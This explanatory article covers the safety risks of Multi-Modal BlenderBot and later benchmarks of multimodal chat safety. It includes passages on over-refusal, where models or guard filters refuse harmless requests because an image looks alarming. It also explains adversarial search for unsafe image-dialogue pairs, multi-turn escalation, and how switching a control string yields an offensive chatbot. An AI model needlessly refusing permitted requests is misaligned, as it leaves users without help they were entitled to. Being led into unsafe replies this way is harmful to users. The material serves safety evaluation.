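# Releasing a multimodal chat model without safeguards: the risks and the remedies

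## What did the makers of Multi-Modal BlenderBot warn about?

A multimodal chat model is a program that converses about images as well as text. A user can show it a photograph with a remark or question, and it replies to both. Such programs are common today, and some also produce images, but in 2020 they were still mainly a research subject. Among the better early ones was Multi-Modal BlenderBot, built by Kurt Shuster, Eric Michael Smith, Da Ju and Jason Weston at Facebook AI Research. Shuster, Smith and colleagues (2020) first described it in *Multi-Modal Open-Domain Dialogue*. Shuster, Smith and colleagues (2021) presented a revised version under the same title at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, and near the end of the paper they described what might go wrong if they released the model to the public as-is.

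Releasing a model as-is means publishing it with no safety measures beyond any that came from its training. Developers who train a model and decide on its release face the same choice today with far more capable systems.

### How the model works

The researchers began with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's output. It had been trained only to predict the next comment in a thread, using 1.5 billion comments from the discussion site Reddit. A model trained this way learns fluent English, but it also learns the manners of internet forum users. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues had already turned a model of this kind into BlenderBot, a text-only chatbot, by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Here the dataset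 consisted of conversations that display empathy, knowledge and personality.

A text model cannot take in pixels, so the researchers put an image encoder in front of it. They chose Faster R-CNN, an object-detection network that turns a picture into 100 lists of 2,048 numbers, roughly one for each region of interest. A small added layer converts these lists into the format the language model uses to represent pieces of words. The language model then processes the converted picture, labeled as an image, together with the text of the conversation. The researchers also tried adding the picture after the model had encoded the text, but got slightly worse results on conversations about images. The model still answers only in text, so any unsafe output will be text, not images.

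The researchers trained the model in two steps, keeping the image encoder fixed throughout. They first trained it to write captions, using more than 120,000 images with five captions each. Then they fine-tuned it on five sets of conversations at once, which were the four text-only sets used for BlenderBot and Image-Chat, a set of 200,000 dialogues about as many images. Crowdworkers had written the Image-Chat dialogues in 215 assigned styles, such as "Cheerful" and "Cruel", which are grouped into positive, neutral and negative. The model received the style as text alongside the image and learned to answer in that style.

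One way to measure how much the picture influences the reply is perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts the reply a person actually wrote (lower is better). Giving the model the pictures modestly lowered its average perplexity over whole Image-Chat conversations, from 13.21 to 12.43. The pictures helped most with the opening remark, where there is no earlier dialogue to go on and perplexity fell from 16.03 to 13.66.

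### Where unsafe replies come from

Shuster and colleagues give several reasons why the model may be offensive. It writes each reply from scratch, so nobody can vet all its possible replies in advance, as they could with an older design that picks replies from a fixed set. Its training data includes real conversations from the internet. Image-Chat also deliberately includes negative styles to capture the range of human styles. One could add that none of the five conversation datasets is meant to teach a model to decline requests, which later assistants are routinely trained to do.

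The researchers built two safeguards into some versions of the model. Both were control strings, text added to the model's input to steer the tone or content of its reply. For the first, they labelled every training example according to whether the reply contained male or female words. When running the model, they added the label for "neither", which nudges it away from gendered words and so from misgendering the person in a photograph. For the second, they replaced the specific style of 75% of the training images with one of two broad labels, "positive/neutral" or "negative", and supplied the positive one when running the model. The version with both safeguards is called MMB DegenPos. In the researchers' own tests, the positive string made offensive replies much rarer. But control strings only steer the model, which can still reply in the negative styles, and whoever runs the model supplies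 the string.

To measure offensiveness, the researchers used two other tools, which can also serve as safeguards in a running system. A blocklist is a fixed list of words, and any text containing one of them is marked as offensive. A safety classifier is a separate model that labels an input or a reply as safe or unsafe. It can catch an insult made of inoffensive words, but it also misses some unsafe messages and flags some acceptable ones. ParlAI's *Model Zoo*, the catalogue of models in Facebook's software for dialogue research, reports test results for several classifiers. One of them, tested on 2,598 examples from conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, caught 86% of the unsafe messages and wrongly flagged about 16% of the acceptable ones. If a chat service blocks whatever its classifier flags, these false alarms lead to over-refusal, which means declining or blocking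 harmless requests.

### The warning

Shuster and colleagues warned that if they released Multi-Modal BlenderBot to the general public "as-is without any safety measures in place", bad actors could look for specific dialogues and images that draw an unsafe reply, or "deploy this model in a setting that exploits any safety weaknesses in the model". This single-sentence warning appears in the paper's section on ethical considerations, among the failures that might follow if someone used the model "in an irresponsible manner". The researchers report no attempt to do either thing, and they say that safe conversation was not the focus of their work. The warning is therefore a forecast by people who knew the model well, and it still needs testing.

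Adversarial search means deliberately trying inputs, by hand or by program, until one draws an unsafe reply from the model. Here, each input is an image paired with a dialogue. The usual result of a safety test is a failure rate, the share of tested inputs that draw an unsafe reply. A low rate is reassuring for someone who chats a little and means no harm, but it is poor protection against a person who can keep trying. If one input in 1,000 fails and a searcher simply draws inputs at random, the chance of at least one failure in *n* tries is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 63% after 1,000 tries and 95% after 3,000. A program can make that many tries, and a searcher who learns from near misses should need fewer.

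Someone who deploys the model with hostile intent does not need to find a particular unsafe pair. The deployer, who runs the model for users, chooses the audience, the subject of conversation and any control string. In the makers' own results, the model was less safe when responding to a negative remark, even with a positive control string. If the deployer puts it where hostile talk is normal, users will supply the unsafe pairs in ordinary conversation.

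The sentence blames bad actors for both dangers, which is too narrow. A bad actor is someone who wants the unsafe reply or its effects, whether he uses a service that somebody else runs or deploys the model himself. But a well-meaning, careless deployer can also put the model in front of people for whom its weaknesses matter, such as children, and the harm to them is much the same. The warning's wording does not cover this case, although earlier in the same section the researchers concede that conversational models can produce offensive statements if nobody takes precautions in training or deployment.

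An ordinary user who wants a conversation may also run into an unsafe pair by accident. Shuster and colleagues expected such users to benefit from a partner that is personable, knowledgeable and able to see. Their evaluation gave this some support, since raters who compared conversations about images preferred Multi-Modal BlenderBot to an earlier Facebook model 70% of the time. However, the evaluation used only about 50 conversations per model, and the researchers had left out pictures of recognizable people and pictures whose first speaker in Image-Chat had a negative style. It was therefore a fair test of whether the model is pleasant to talk to, but a weak test of how it responds to awkward photographs.

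### Three kinds of unsafe reply

The makers never define an "unsafe response". They introduce safety as not offending the person in the conversation, and their tests count offensive utterances. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), Emily Dinan, who also worked at Facebook, and her co-authors offered a wider scheme that distinguishes three ways a chatbot can do harm. The invented examples below adapt these to a model that sees pictures.

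The system may start the harm itself. Dinan and her co-authors call this the instigator effect, or the Tay effect, after the Microsoft chatbot that turned abusive on Twitter in 2016. For example, a user might share a photo of a neighbour's barbecue and ask what the model thinks of it, and the model might reply, unprovoked, that the guests look like a bunch of losers.

The system may also agree with someone else's harmful remark, which is called the yea-sayer effect. For example, a user posts a picture of a man in a loud shirt and says that people who dress like that must be stupid. The model answers, "You're so right, they always are." A blocklist would pass this reply because it contains no offensive word, and a classifier would need to process the user's remark as well to detect the harm.

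The impostor effect is unsafe advice in a situation where safety depends on the answer. Suppose a user photographs wild mushrooms and asks whether they are good to eat, and the model, which isn't competent to judge, replies that they look delicious. A measure of offensiveness would score this reply as good because it is friendly and inoffensive. A model could therefore do well on the makers' tests and still give dangerous advice.

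### What the makers published

Both dangers depend on what outsiders can access. In an open-weights release, anyone can download the model's parameters and run or alter it. The text-only BlenderBot was released this way, and Meta's copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *blenderbot-3B*, carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. According to Roller and colleagues, the version with 2.7 billion parameters needs only a single graphics processor, with 16 gigabytes of memory for chatting or 32 gigabytes for fine-tuning. They added what they call a safety layer to the program through which people chat with the model, but admitted that they had "not mitigated all safety issues". They released the model anyway because they believed this would help other researchers understand and fix the remaining problems.

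In a hosted service, by contrast, users reach the model only through the operator's servers, and the operator can filter, log and refuse requests. Meta AI, part of the company formerly called Facebook, ran a public demonstration of a later text chatbot, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), in this way. Users had to be over 18 and agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose, in effect promising not to carry out an adversarial search. Meta AI also released the weights of BlenderBot 3, however, and the demonstration's rules govern only people who use its website.

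In the 2020 version of the Multi-Modal BlenderBot paper, Shuster and colleagues state that they make the training procedure, initial weights and datasets public in ParlAI. In the 2021 version, they promise to release the training procedure and initial weights but do not mention the datasets. The initial weights are those of the model before fine-tuning, in all likelihood the plain Reddit model, which ParlAI lists separately as "Reddit 2.7B".

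ParlAI's *v0.9.4 release* notes list the project as new, and the Model Zoo has an entry for only one trained version, MMB DegenPos, which uses both control strings. The sample command in that entry leaves the location of the fine-tuned file blank, whereas the entry for the text-only BlenderBot has a working reference to the weights. The project page, which Shuster, Smith and colleagues keep under the paper's title, points to a model card (a short document on a model's uses and limits) and includes a request that anyone who uses "the models" cite the paper. It is unclear from these sources whether outsiders could download the tuned weights, or under what licence. The project is no longer active, and ParlAI's code has been read-only since November 2023.

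The uncertainty matters less than it might seem. The makers published the procedure and the starting weights so that others could reproduce their results in full, and their own training runs used eight graphics processors, which a university group or a small company could afford. The effort of rebuilding the model would put off a casual mischief-maker, who has easier ways to get a rude chatbot, but it would not stop a determined one. A rebuilt copy has only the safeguards its builder chooses to include.

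## How can an image make a harmless reply unsafe?

Shuster and colleagues remark that precautions may matter even more for a model that takes images as input, because otherwise safe text can become offensive beside certain images. They do not develop the point, and the blocklist and classifier they used could not have detected such cases because both processed only text.

Suppose a user sends a photo of a small boy reaching for a bar of chocolate and asks, "Can he have a piece?" The model replies, "Of course, he's earned a treat!" Few people would object. But if the photo shows a dog instead, the same reply is bad advice, because chocolate is poisonous to dogs. The photo, the question and the reply are each harmless on their own, so a checker that examines them separately will pass all three.

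Whether a reply is safe therefore depends on the image and the earlier dialogue as well as the reply itself. If the user had written two messages earlier that he was sick of the neighbour's dog, it would be wrong to tell him that chocolate would make the dog ill, even though that is correct.

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, give a simple way to check whether a risk really lies in the combination. They cross two images with two requests and mark each of the four combinations 1 if it is risky and 0 if it is not. Writing fᵢⱼ for the mark of image *i* with request *j*, they compute

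Δ = (f₀₀ − f₀₁) − (f₁₀ − f₁₁).

In the example, let image 0 show the dog and image 1 the boy. Request 0 asks whether he can have a piece of the chocolate, and request 1 asks what brand it is. Only the dog image paired with request 0 is risky, so Δ = (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. If the risk came from the image alone, or from the request alone, Δ would be 0.

### Hateful memes

In 2020, the year Multi-Modal BlenderBot first appeared, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues at Facebook AI studied a version of this problem in memes, here meaning pictures with a caption written across them. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* gives the example of the caption "love the way you smell today", which is a compliment over a picture of roses and an insult over a picture of a skunk.

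Their dataset contains 10,000 memes. It counts a meme as hateful if it attacks people for a characteristic such as ethnicity, religion or disability, so the skunk meme would be mean but not hateful. For hateful memes, annotators looked for a replacement picture that made the meme harmless, and for a replacement caption that did the same. When only the picture changes, a hateful meme and a harmless one share the same caption, so a system that reads only captions must get one of them wrong. In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only when the picture and caption are combined, and another 40% are their harmless counterparts. The remaining 20% is split equally between memes whose caption or picture is hateful by itself and randomly chosen harmless memes. Half of the test set is hateful, so guessing scores 50%.

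People labelled 84.7% of the test memes correctly. A classifier that used only the captions reached 62.8%, and classifiers that used only the pictures reached about 53%, barely better than guessing. The best system that used both reached 69.5%. Adding the picture therefore improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points, but the best system was still 15 points less accurate than people. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (Velioglu and Rose, 2020) reports 76.5% accuracy and third place among 3,173 participants in the competition that followed. The organizers used a different test set, so this score isn't directly comparable with the human one.

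These systems only had to label memes that other people had made. A chat model that comments on a photograph is in effect writing the caption, so a classifier that guards it has to check at every turn of the conversation whether the image and the reply are harmful in combination.

### Ordinary requests in the wrong place

Later tests asked models to reply. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced one called SIUO. Its main part is 167 human-written cases, each pairing an innocuous image with an innocuous text that together point to something harmful. The cases cover nine areas, including self-harm, privacy and dangerous behaviour such as flying a kite near power lines. Safety filters from Microsoft's Azure and Google's Gemini rated about 95% and 96% of the inputs as safe. Human judges then rated the replies of 15 models from 2023 and 2024. The safest model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, replied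 unsafely in about 47% of cases, and 13 of the 15 did so in more than half.

With only 167 cases, sampling error alone is about 8 percentage points either way, so the order of the leading models means little. The failure rates also depend on who writes the cases. According to an AI judge, Gemini 1.5 failed on 48% of the human-written cases but about 25% of a further 102 that people had selected and edited from an AI model's drafts. The human writers set out to write hard cases and evidently succeeded, so their results show how often models fail on hard cases.

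In *Multimodal Situational Safety*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) came closer to the example of the boy and the dog by pairing the same request with an image of a safe scene and one of an unsafe scene. A question about how to practise running needs only an ordinary answer if the image shows a clear walkway, but it needs a warning if the image shows the edge of a cliff. Their test, MSSBench, has 1,960 pairs of request and image, 1,200 for a chat assistant and 760 for a household robot. They tested eight models and used GPT-4o to classify the replies as safe or unsafe.

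In the safe chat scenes, the models responded appropriately 95% to 99% of the time. In the unsafe ones, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed in 56.5% of cases, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in 65.7% and GPT-4o in 80.2%, while the five open-weights models failed in 92% to 98%. The open-weights models scored close to what a model would score if it ignored the picture and answered every request, getting all the safe scenes right and all the unsafe ones wrong. The robot tasks were harder, and even Claude failed in 86.6% of the unsafe scenes.

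All these models are now old. In November 2026, He and colleagues published results on both tests for Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer open-weights model with 4 billion parameters, using a larger model from the same family as judge. On MSSBench it scored 57% averaged over safe and unsafe scenes, where a model that answered everything would score 50%. On SIUO, 47% of its replies were both safe and useful, about the same as GPT-4o in 2024 under a different judge. A small model that anyone can download has roughly caught up with a leading model from two years earlier, but it still fails about half the time on hard cases. A much larger 2026 model may do considerably better, but He and colleagues did not test one this way.

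They also tested the combination directly, with 120 sets of two images and two requests. In 60 of these sets, Δ was not 0. Neither Qwen3-VL-4B nor the 8-billion-parameter version judged the risk of all four image-request pairs correctly in any of those 60. That is no better than guessing, though an unfamiliar answer format may partly explain it. A guard model that He and colleagues had trained for the task judged all four pairs correctly in 19 of the 60.

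A test measures whether a model understands an image and text together only if the text alone does not reveal the danger. *VLSBench* (2024) reports that several widely used image-safety tests do not meet this condition. Training on text alone was enough to teach models to refuse the unsafe inputs in these tests, so a good score is not evidence that a model connects the image with the text. This objection applies less to MSSBench, which uses the same text with each pair of scenes. *MCBench* (2026) extends the pairing to sound, so a model must combine an image, an audio clip and a spoken remark to judge a request.

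### Harm that emerges over several turns

A conversation gives the context more time to change. *SafeMT* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared single harmful requests with longer dialogues that pursue the same aims. It tested 17 models on 2,000 requests with images and 8,000 dialogues of two, four, six or eight turns. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, and its verdicts matched human labels on 89% of a sample. The table gives the failure rates of five of the models.

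| Model | Single request | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 36% | 47% | 49% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17% | 32% | 34% | 36% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11% | 19% | 30% | 35% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18% | 42% | 49% | 51% | 57% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 41% | 42% | 54% | 51% | 54% |

All 17 models failed more often in eight-turn dialogues than on single requests, and for ten of them the largest increase came between one turn and two. A developer who tests only single requests will therefore underestimate how often a model fails. The models were also inconsistent, and could respond to the same aim unsafely in dialogues of two and eight turns but safely in those of four and six.

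These rates measure how well a model's caution lasts, because every request is harmful in itself and the dialogues are deliberate attempts to have it answered. They only indirectly measure whether the model detects harmless parts combining into something harmful. Zhu and colleagues also counted advice on health, money and law as safe only if the reply stated that it was not professional advice. Every model failed on financial advice more than 65% of the time, but some of those replies may only have lacked a disclaimer.

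*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests changing context more directly. Each dialogue has three user turns about an everyday photograph, and each harmful dialogue is paired with one that has the same picture and much the same wording but an innocent aim. For example, a hiker might sensibly ask where the rock at a viewpoint could give way, but the same question is sinister from someone who has just talked of causing an accident. In half of the design, called escalation, the user reveals the harmful aim only at the end. In the other half, called context switch, the user reveals it at the start and then asks questions that look innocent.

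The benchmark has 12,032 dialogues and 18,048 questions about what the user wants, based on 752 photographs and altered versions of them. Liu and colleagues tested 15 models, seven of them proprietary. GPT-5-mini graded the replies from 1 to 5, for safety in the harmful dialogues and for helpfulness in the matching harmless ones, so the results are average grades, not failure rates.

| Model | Safety, escalation | Safety, context switch | Helpfulness, escalation twins | Helpfulness, context-switch twins |
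|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 3.40 | 4.50 | 3.82 | 4.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.32 | 4.00 | 3.45 | 2.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.90 | 4.50 | 3.48 | 3.70 |
| GPT 4.1 | 2.45 | 2.85 | 3.55 | 3.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.53 | 2.78 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 2.49 | 2.27 | 3.23 | 3.19 |

Even strong models find harm much harder to recognize when it emerges late in a dialogue. Each question about the user's aim offered four descriptions of what the user wanted. In harmful escalating dialogues, Claude Opus 4.5 chose a wrong description 17% of the time, GPT 5.2 25%, GPT 4.1 37%, and Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open-weights model, 44%. When the user had revealed the aim at the start, the error rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2 fell to 4% and 6%.

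A model that recognizes a harmful aim may still reply unsafely. Qwen3-VL-32B identified harmful aims in escalating dialogues more often than any other open-weights model, yet its safety grade on those dialogues was among the lowest of all 15 models. Developers can reduce this weakness, since the best models in this comparison, which date from late 2025, were clearly more careful than GPT 4.1, released earlier that year.

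### When the picture causes a false alarm

The opposite error, over-refusal, is to refuse a harmless request because the picture looks alarming. If a user photographs a kitchen knife on a chopping board covered in beetroot juice and asks how to get the stain out, the model may mistake the juice for blood and decline to help. Both errors occur when the model fails to work out what the picture and words mean together.

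The models of 2024 were seldom oversensitive on MSSBench, failing in only 1% to 5% of safe chat scenes. This is weak evidence of good judgment, since they hardly reacted to dangerous scenes either. When Zhou and colleagues had models reason explicitly about safety, average performance improved, but the models became oversensitive in safe scenes.

The loss of helpfulness is clearer in more cautious models. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest safety grade in escalating dialogues, but on the harmless counterparts of the context-switch dialogues it was less helpful than every other model except the much weaker InstructBLIP. It was also clearly less helpful in the context-switch setting when it saw the photograph than when it read a description of the scene, which suggests that the image itself contributed to the excess caution. GPT 5.2 scored well on both safety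 and helpfulness in the same setting, so a model can be safe without refusing needlessly.

A separate guard model can cause the same problem. He et al. placed several guard models in front of Qwen3-VL-4B to screen requests before it answered. One of the strictest, GuardReasoner-Omni-7B, raised the share of safe results on the *VLSBench* test from 59% to almost 100%, but it also cut the average score on four tests that require sensible help in context from 67% to 48%, a loss that the safety result alone would not show.

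Part of the difficulty is that the best reply is often neither plain help nor refusal. He and colleagues describe a user who asks where the elevator is and sends a picture of flames and smoke. Directions to the elevator would be dangerous, but a refusal leaves the person in a burning building. A good assistant would warn against the elevator and explain how to get out safely. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* makes a similar point about users who express suicidal thoughts, for whom a bare refusal may count as safe but is no help. A classifier with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" cannot indicate that such a reply is needed.

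### How common are such cases?

None of these benchmarks measures how often dangerous combinations arise in real use. Half the scenes in MSSBench are unsafe because its makers wanted a balanced test, and the share is surely far smaller among the photographs people send to chat models.

The number of unsafe replies depends heavily on the share of conversations that contain a dangerous combination. Suppose, for illustration, that the share is one in 10,000, that the model misses half of these combinations, and that it needlessly refuses in 2% of all other conversations. A million conversations would then produce 50 unsafe replies and about 20,000 needless refusals. If dangerous combinations were ten times as common, there would be 500 unsafe replies and almost the same number of refusals. The counts alone are not enough to judge which error is worse, since most refusals waste a minute of the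 user's time, while one unsafe reply might lead to the death of his dog or to much greater harm. Operators with records of real conversations are in the best position to estimate the share.

When someone is deliberately trying to get unsafe replies, the relevant figure is the failure rate on cases chosen for their difficulty, which SIUO and SafeMT measure. At the rates they report, that person would often need only a few tries.

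## How safe was the model, by its makers' own tests?

The tests described so far mostly use cases that people chose or wrote to be difficult, but Shuster and colleagues tested Multi-Modal BlenderBot on ordinary photographs from Image-Chat. They told the model which style to use and counted how many of its replies a safety classifier and a blocklist marked as offensive. They tested four versions, so the results also indicate how much each of the two control strings helped.

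### How the control strings work

The first measure, degendering, reduces the number of gendered words in the model's replies. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Queens are Powerful too* for chatbots trained on dialogues from a fantasy game, in which 73% of the gendered words were male.

During training, Shuster and colleagues placed a label before each reply to indicate whether it contained gendered words. When they gave the finished model the label for "neither", it mostly wrote replies without such words.

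The makers checked the effect on ConvAI2, a set of text conversations between people getting to know each other. Without degendering, 6.25% of the model's replies contained male words and 3.90% contained female words. With it, the figures fell to 0.65% and 0.85%. The string clearly works, but the makers had said they worried that the model might misgender a person in a photograph, and ConvAI2 has no photographs. The string may work less well with photographs, because a picture of a person is more likely to prompt words like "he" and "she" than a chat about hobbies is.

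The second measure is a broad style label, "positive/neutral". The basic model needs a style before it can discuss an image, and it applies that style to everything, so a model told to be playful will be playful even about a war memorial. The broad label lets it reply pleasantly without sticking to one mood. It still learned the specific styles from the quarter of the training images that kept them.

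### What the classifier flagged

The table gives the percentage of replies that the classifier flagged as offensive. In each cell, the first figure is for a version without degendering and the second is for the matching version with degendering. The results for the four specific styles and the two broad labels come from separately trained versions of the model.

| Style string | Opening remark about a photo | Reply to a positive remark | Reply to a negative remark |
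|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 3.34 → 2.64 | 2.41 → 1.50 | 3.81 → 3.19 |
| Relaxed | 16.86 → 7.30 | 3.87 → 2.55 | 6.47 → 4.43 |
| Angry | 79.46 → 77.46 | 67.07 → 53.90 | 62.62 → 51.64 |
| Cruel | 98.76 → 95.16 | 77.57 → 58.28 | 73.67 → 57.00 |
| Positive/neutral | 16.88 → 9.82 | 7.00 → 4.56 | 12.98 → 8.86 |
| Negative | 67.20 → 71.96 | 30.96 → 25.86 | 31.05 → 25.42 |

For comparison, the classifier flagged 35.76% of the opening remarks that crowdworkers had written for the same set of photos.

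Shuster and colleagues write that degendering reduced toxicity "across all styles", but their table has one exception. With the negative string, the rate for opening remarks rose from 67.20% to 71.96%. All the model's rates for opening remarks are multiples of 0.02%, which suggests about 5,000 replies per setting, and a rise of almost 5 percentage points is unlikely to be sampling error with samples of that size. However, each version was a separate training run, and two runs of the same version might also differ by a few points. Degendering lowered the rate in the other 17 comparisons, so it probably helps in general. One possible reason is that most insults are about people, and replies without gendered words are less likely to be about people.

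With both safeguards in place, a negative remark from the other speaker almost doubled the rate of flagged replies, from 4.56% to 8.86%. In the angry and cruel settings, however, the model was slightly less offensive after a negative remark.

Replies later in a conversation generally had lower rates than opening remarks, and the makers do not discuss this difference. The earlier remark may have diluted the influence of the cruel string, but that does not explain why the rate for "Relaxed" also fell, from 16.86% to 3.87% after a positive remark. The classifier may work differently on opening remarks, which often describe a scene, than on answers to another person.

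These rates are per reply, but the model had seven turns in each conversation about a photo in the makers' trials with people. If its first turn has a 9.82% chance of being flagged, each of the next six has a 4.56% chance, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one flagged reply is 1 − 0.9018 × 0.9544⁶, or about 32%. The makers tested only the first two turns, so the rates for the other five are assumed.

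### Why the blocklist found almost nothing

The blocklist flagged none of the opening remarks in either positive/neutral setting. It flagged at most 0.38% of opening remarks, for the degendered model set to "Cruel", and at most 1.42% in the second round. When the model without degendering was set to "Cruel", the classifier flagged nearly 99% of its opening remarks, while the blocklist flagged 0.06%.

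The blocklist is a public collection of obscenities, which garak, a program for testing language models, also uses for string matching. It flagged just 0.03% of the opening remarks in the Image-Chat dialogues. The crowdworkers who wrote the dialogues rarely used obscenities, even when they were being cruel, and the model learned to make cruel remarks without obscenities too.

The classifier's training prepared it for this. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that the current classifier would mark as safe. They then retrained the classifier on these messages and repeated the process twice. Only 1% to 3% of the messages written to fool a classifier contained an obscenity, compared with 18% of offensive messages written without that goal. A classifier trained on such examples must rely on something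 other than swear words. On the project's web page, Dinan and colleagues show one of their classifiers labelling "i hate you" as unacceptable with 99.95% confidence, though it contains no obscenity.

The blocklist missed almost every cruel reply in the test, so its near-zero rates are not evidence that the model was safe.

### What to make of the human figure

The crowdworkers' assigned styles may explain why the classifier flagged 36% of their remarks, since some of them had been told to be cruel or angry. If the classifier flagged their negative remarks as often as the model's (67%) and their other remarks as often as the model's positive/neutral ones (17%), the overall rate would be 36% if about three in eight of their remarks were negative. That share is plausible for a dataset designed to include negative styles, so the 36% rate alone is not good evidence that the classifier is too strict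 to be useful.

This also makes the comparison with people unfair to them. With both safeguards, the model's rate of 9.82% is far below the human rate of 35.76%, but the model had a pleasant style and many of the people did not. A fairer comparison would be with people who also wrote in positive or neutral styles, but Shuster and colleagues do not give that figure.

The classifier's standard is also broad. Dinan and colleagues counted a message as offensive if it would be out of place in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. When Multi-Modal BlenderBot was shown a picture of a beach and told to be narcissistic, it replied that its own beach was much nicer. A strict judge might call that boorish reply unacceptable between strangers, but it harms nobody. In a tally of flagged replies, it may count the same as a vicious insult.

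The classifier also makes plain mistakes. When Dinan and colleagues tested their final single-message version on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, it caught 86% of the offensive ones, but 29% of the comments it flagged were harmless. Most comments in the test were harmless, so it wrongly flagged only about 4% of the harmless ones. The error rate could be quite different for remarks about photographs. The classifier's harmless training examples came from Wikipedia discussions and friendly small talk, so it might well flag a complaint about the rain in a holiday picture.

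Shuster and colleagues report no human ratings of offensiveness, which could have shown how many of the classifier's flags were correct. Crowdworkers who chatted with the model without images did mark faults in individual replies, but only for contradiction, bad English, repetition, irrelevance and nonsense. Without a human check, 9.82% is not a dependable failure rate. The true figure could be lower because of false alarms, or higher because the classifier missed unsafe replies. The differences between settings are more trustworthy, since the same classifier judged them all. Its mistakes would have to be extremely uneven across settings to explain a gap as large as the one between "Cheerful" and "Cruel".

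### A test of a seeing model that ignored the picture

A classifier that receives only the words of a reply must give "That's the ugliest thing I've ever seen" the same label whether it describes a multi-storey car park, which is a matter of taste, or the user's baby, which is an insult.

Dinan and colleagues released one version of their classifier that takes a single message and another that also takes the dialogue before it. Neither accepts an image. Shuster and colleagues do not say which version they used, but the choice makes no difference for opening remarks, which have no earlier dialogue. The classifier therefore classified remarks about a photograph without the photograph or any other context.

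Context matters a lot even in text. When Dinan and colleagues asked people to continue a conversation with an offensive reply that the classifier would miss, people succeeded on average 2.89 times out of 5, compared with 1.6 times in the last round of writing single messages. The researchers then trained classifiers on these replies and measured them by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of offensive messages a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The best classifier scored 66.4 when it received the dialogue, and the same type of classifier scored 59.0 without it. Dinan and colleagues mention images as another kind of context in which people can be offensive, but they studied only text. The safety tests for chatbots that ParlAI later offered also send the model only text and examine only its text replies.

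Even with a text classifier, Shuster and colleagues could have learned something about how images affect the offensiveness of the model's replies. They trained a version that never received images, and raters preferred the replies of the version with images by 80% to 20%. But they report no offensiveness figures for the version without images, so it is unclear whether images make the model's replies more or less likely to be insulting.

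### Did the safeguards make the model worse company?

A developer will be more willing to use a safeguard if it doesn't make people like the model less. Shuster and colleagues conclude that theirs didn't, and none of the differences they found was statistically significant. In text conversations, raters split evenly between the model with degendering and the model without it. When raters compared opening remarks about a photo, 44% preferred the version with both safeguards and 56% the version with neither.

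These comparisons were too small to rule out a modest loss. The makers collected just over 100 ratings for each pair of models in the text conversations. With 100 ratings, a split has to reach 61 to 39 to count as significant by the usual standard, so a real but smaller preference would often go undetected. The degendered model also did slightly worse when people chatted with it. They gave it an average of 4.59 out of 5 for engagingness, compared with 4.70 for the model without degendering, and marked 3.9% of its replies as contradictory, compared with 2.2%. Both differences could be due to chance.

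Raters judged the version with both safeguards, MMB DegenPos, only on its opening remarks. The model that beat an earlier Facebook system in 70% of comparisons had neither safeguard. So the evidence that people enjoy talking to Multi-Modal BlenderBot about pictures comes from a different version than the evidence that it can be made less offensive. Still, nothing in the results suggests that the safeguards make it much worse to talk to, and a small loss of charm would be worth accepting for far fewer insults.

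### Whoever sets the string decides how safe the model is

The choice of string mattered much more than degendering. In MMB DegenPos, which has both safeguards, the classifier flagged 9.82% of opening remarks with the positive/neutral string and 71.96% with the negative one. Only a few words of input differed between the two tests, which used the same weights and photographs.

The makers did not choose the safest setting they tested. When the version with degendering alone was given the string "Cheerful", only 2.64% of its opening remarks were flagged. They preferred the broad label because a model that is cheerful about every photo seems contrived. That is reasonable for a research project about good conversation, but someone running the model for children might choose differently.

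Whoever runs the model makes this choice and can get a nasty chatbot just by changing the string. Leaving the negative styles out of the training data would have removed this convenient setting, but the model would still have had whatever it learned from Reddit.

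## How quickly can someone find an unsafe image and dialogue?

In the simplest search, someone tries inputs at random and learns nothing from the results. If a share *p* of inputs draws an unsafe reply, each try is safe with probability 1 − *p*. All of *n* independent tries are safe with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one unsafe reply is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If Multi-Modal BlenderBot's true failure rate with both safeguards were the 9.82% that the classifier flagged, someone who showed the model 20 photographs would have an 87% chance of getting at least one unsafe remark. If a model failed on one input in 10,000, a person would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of getting one. The table gives the figures for several failure rates, assuming that a person needs 30 seconds per try and a program needs one second.

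| Failure rate | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 95% chance | Time for 95%, by hand | Time for 95%, by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.82% | 7 | 29 | 15 minutes | half a minute |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 2.5 hours | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 25 hours | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 6,900 | about 30,000 | 250 hours | 8 hours |
| 1 in a million | about 690,000 | about 3 million | 25,000 hours | 35 days |

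A program can also make many tries at once. With 100 tries running in parallel, the 35 days in the last row drop to about eight hours.

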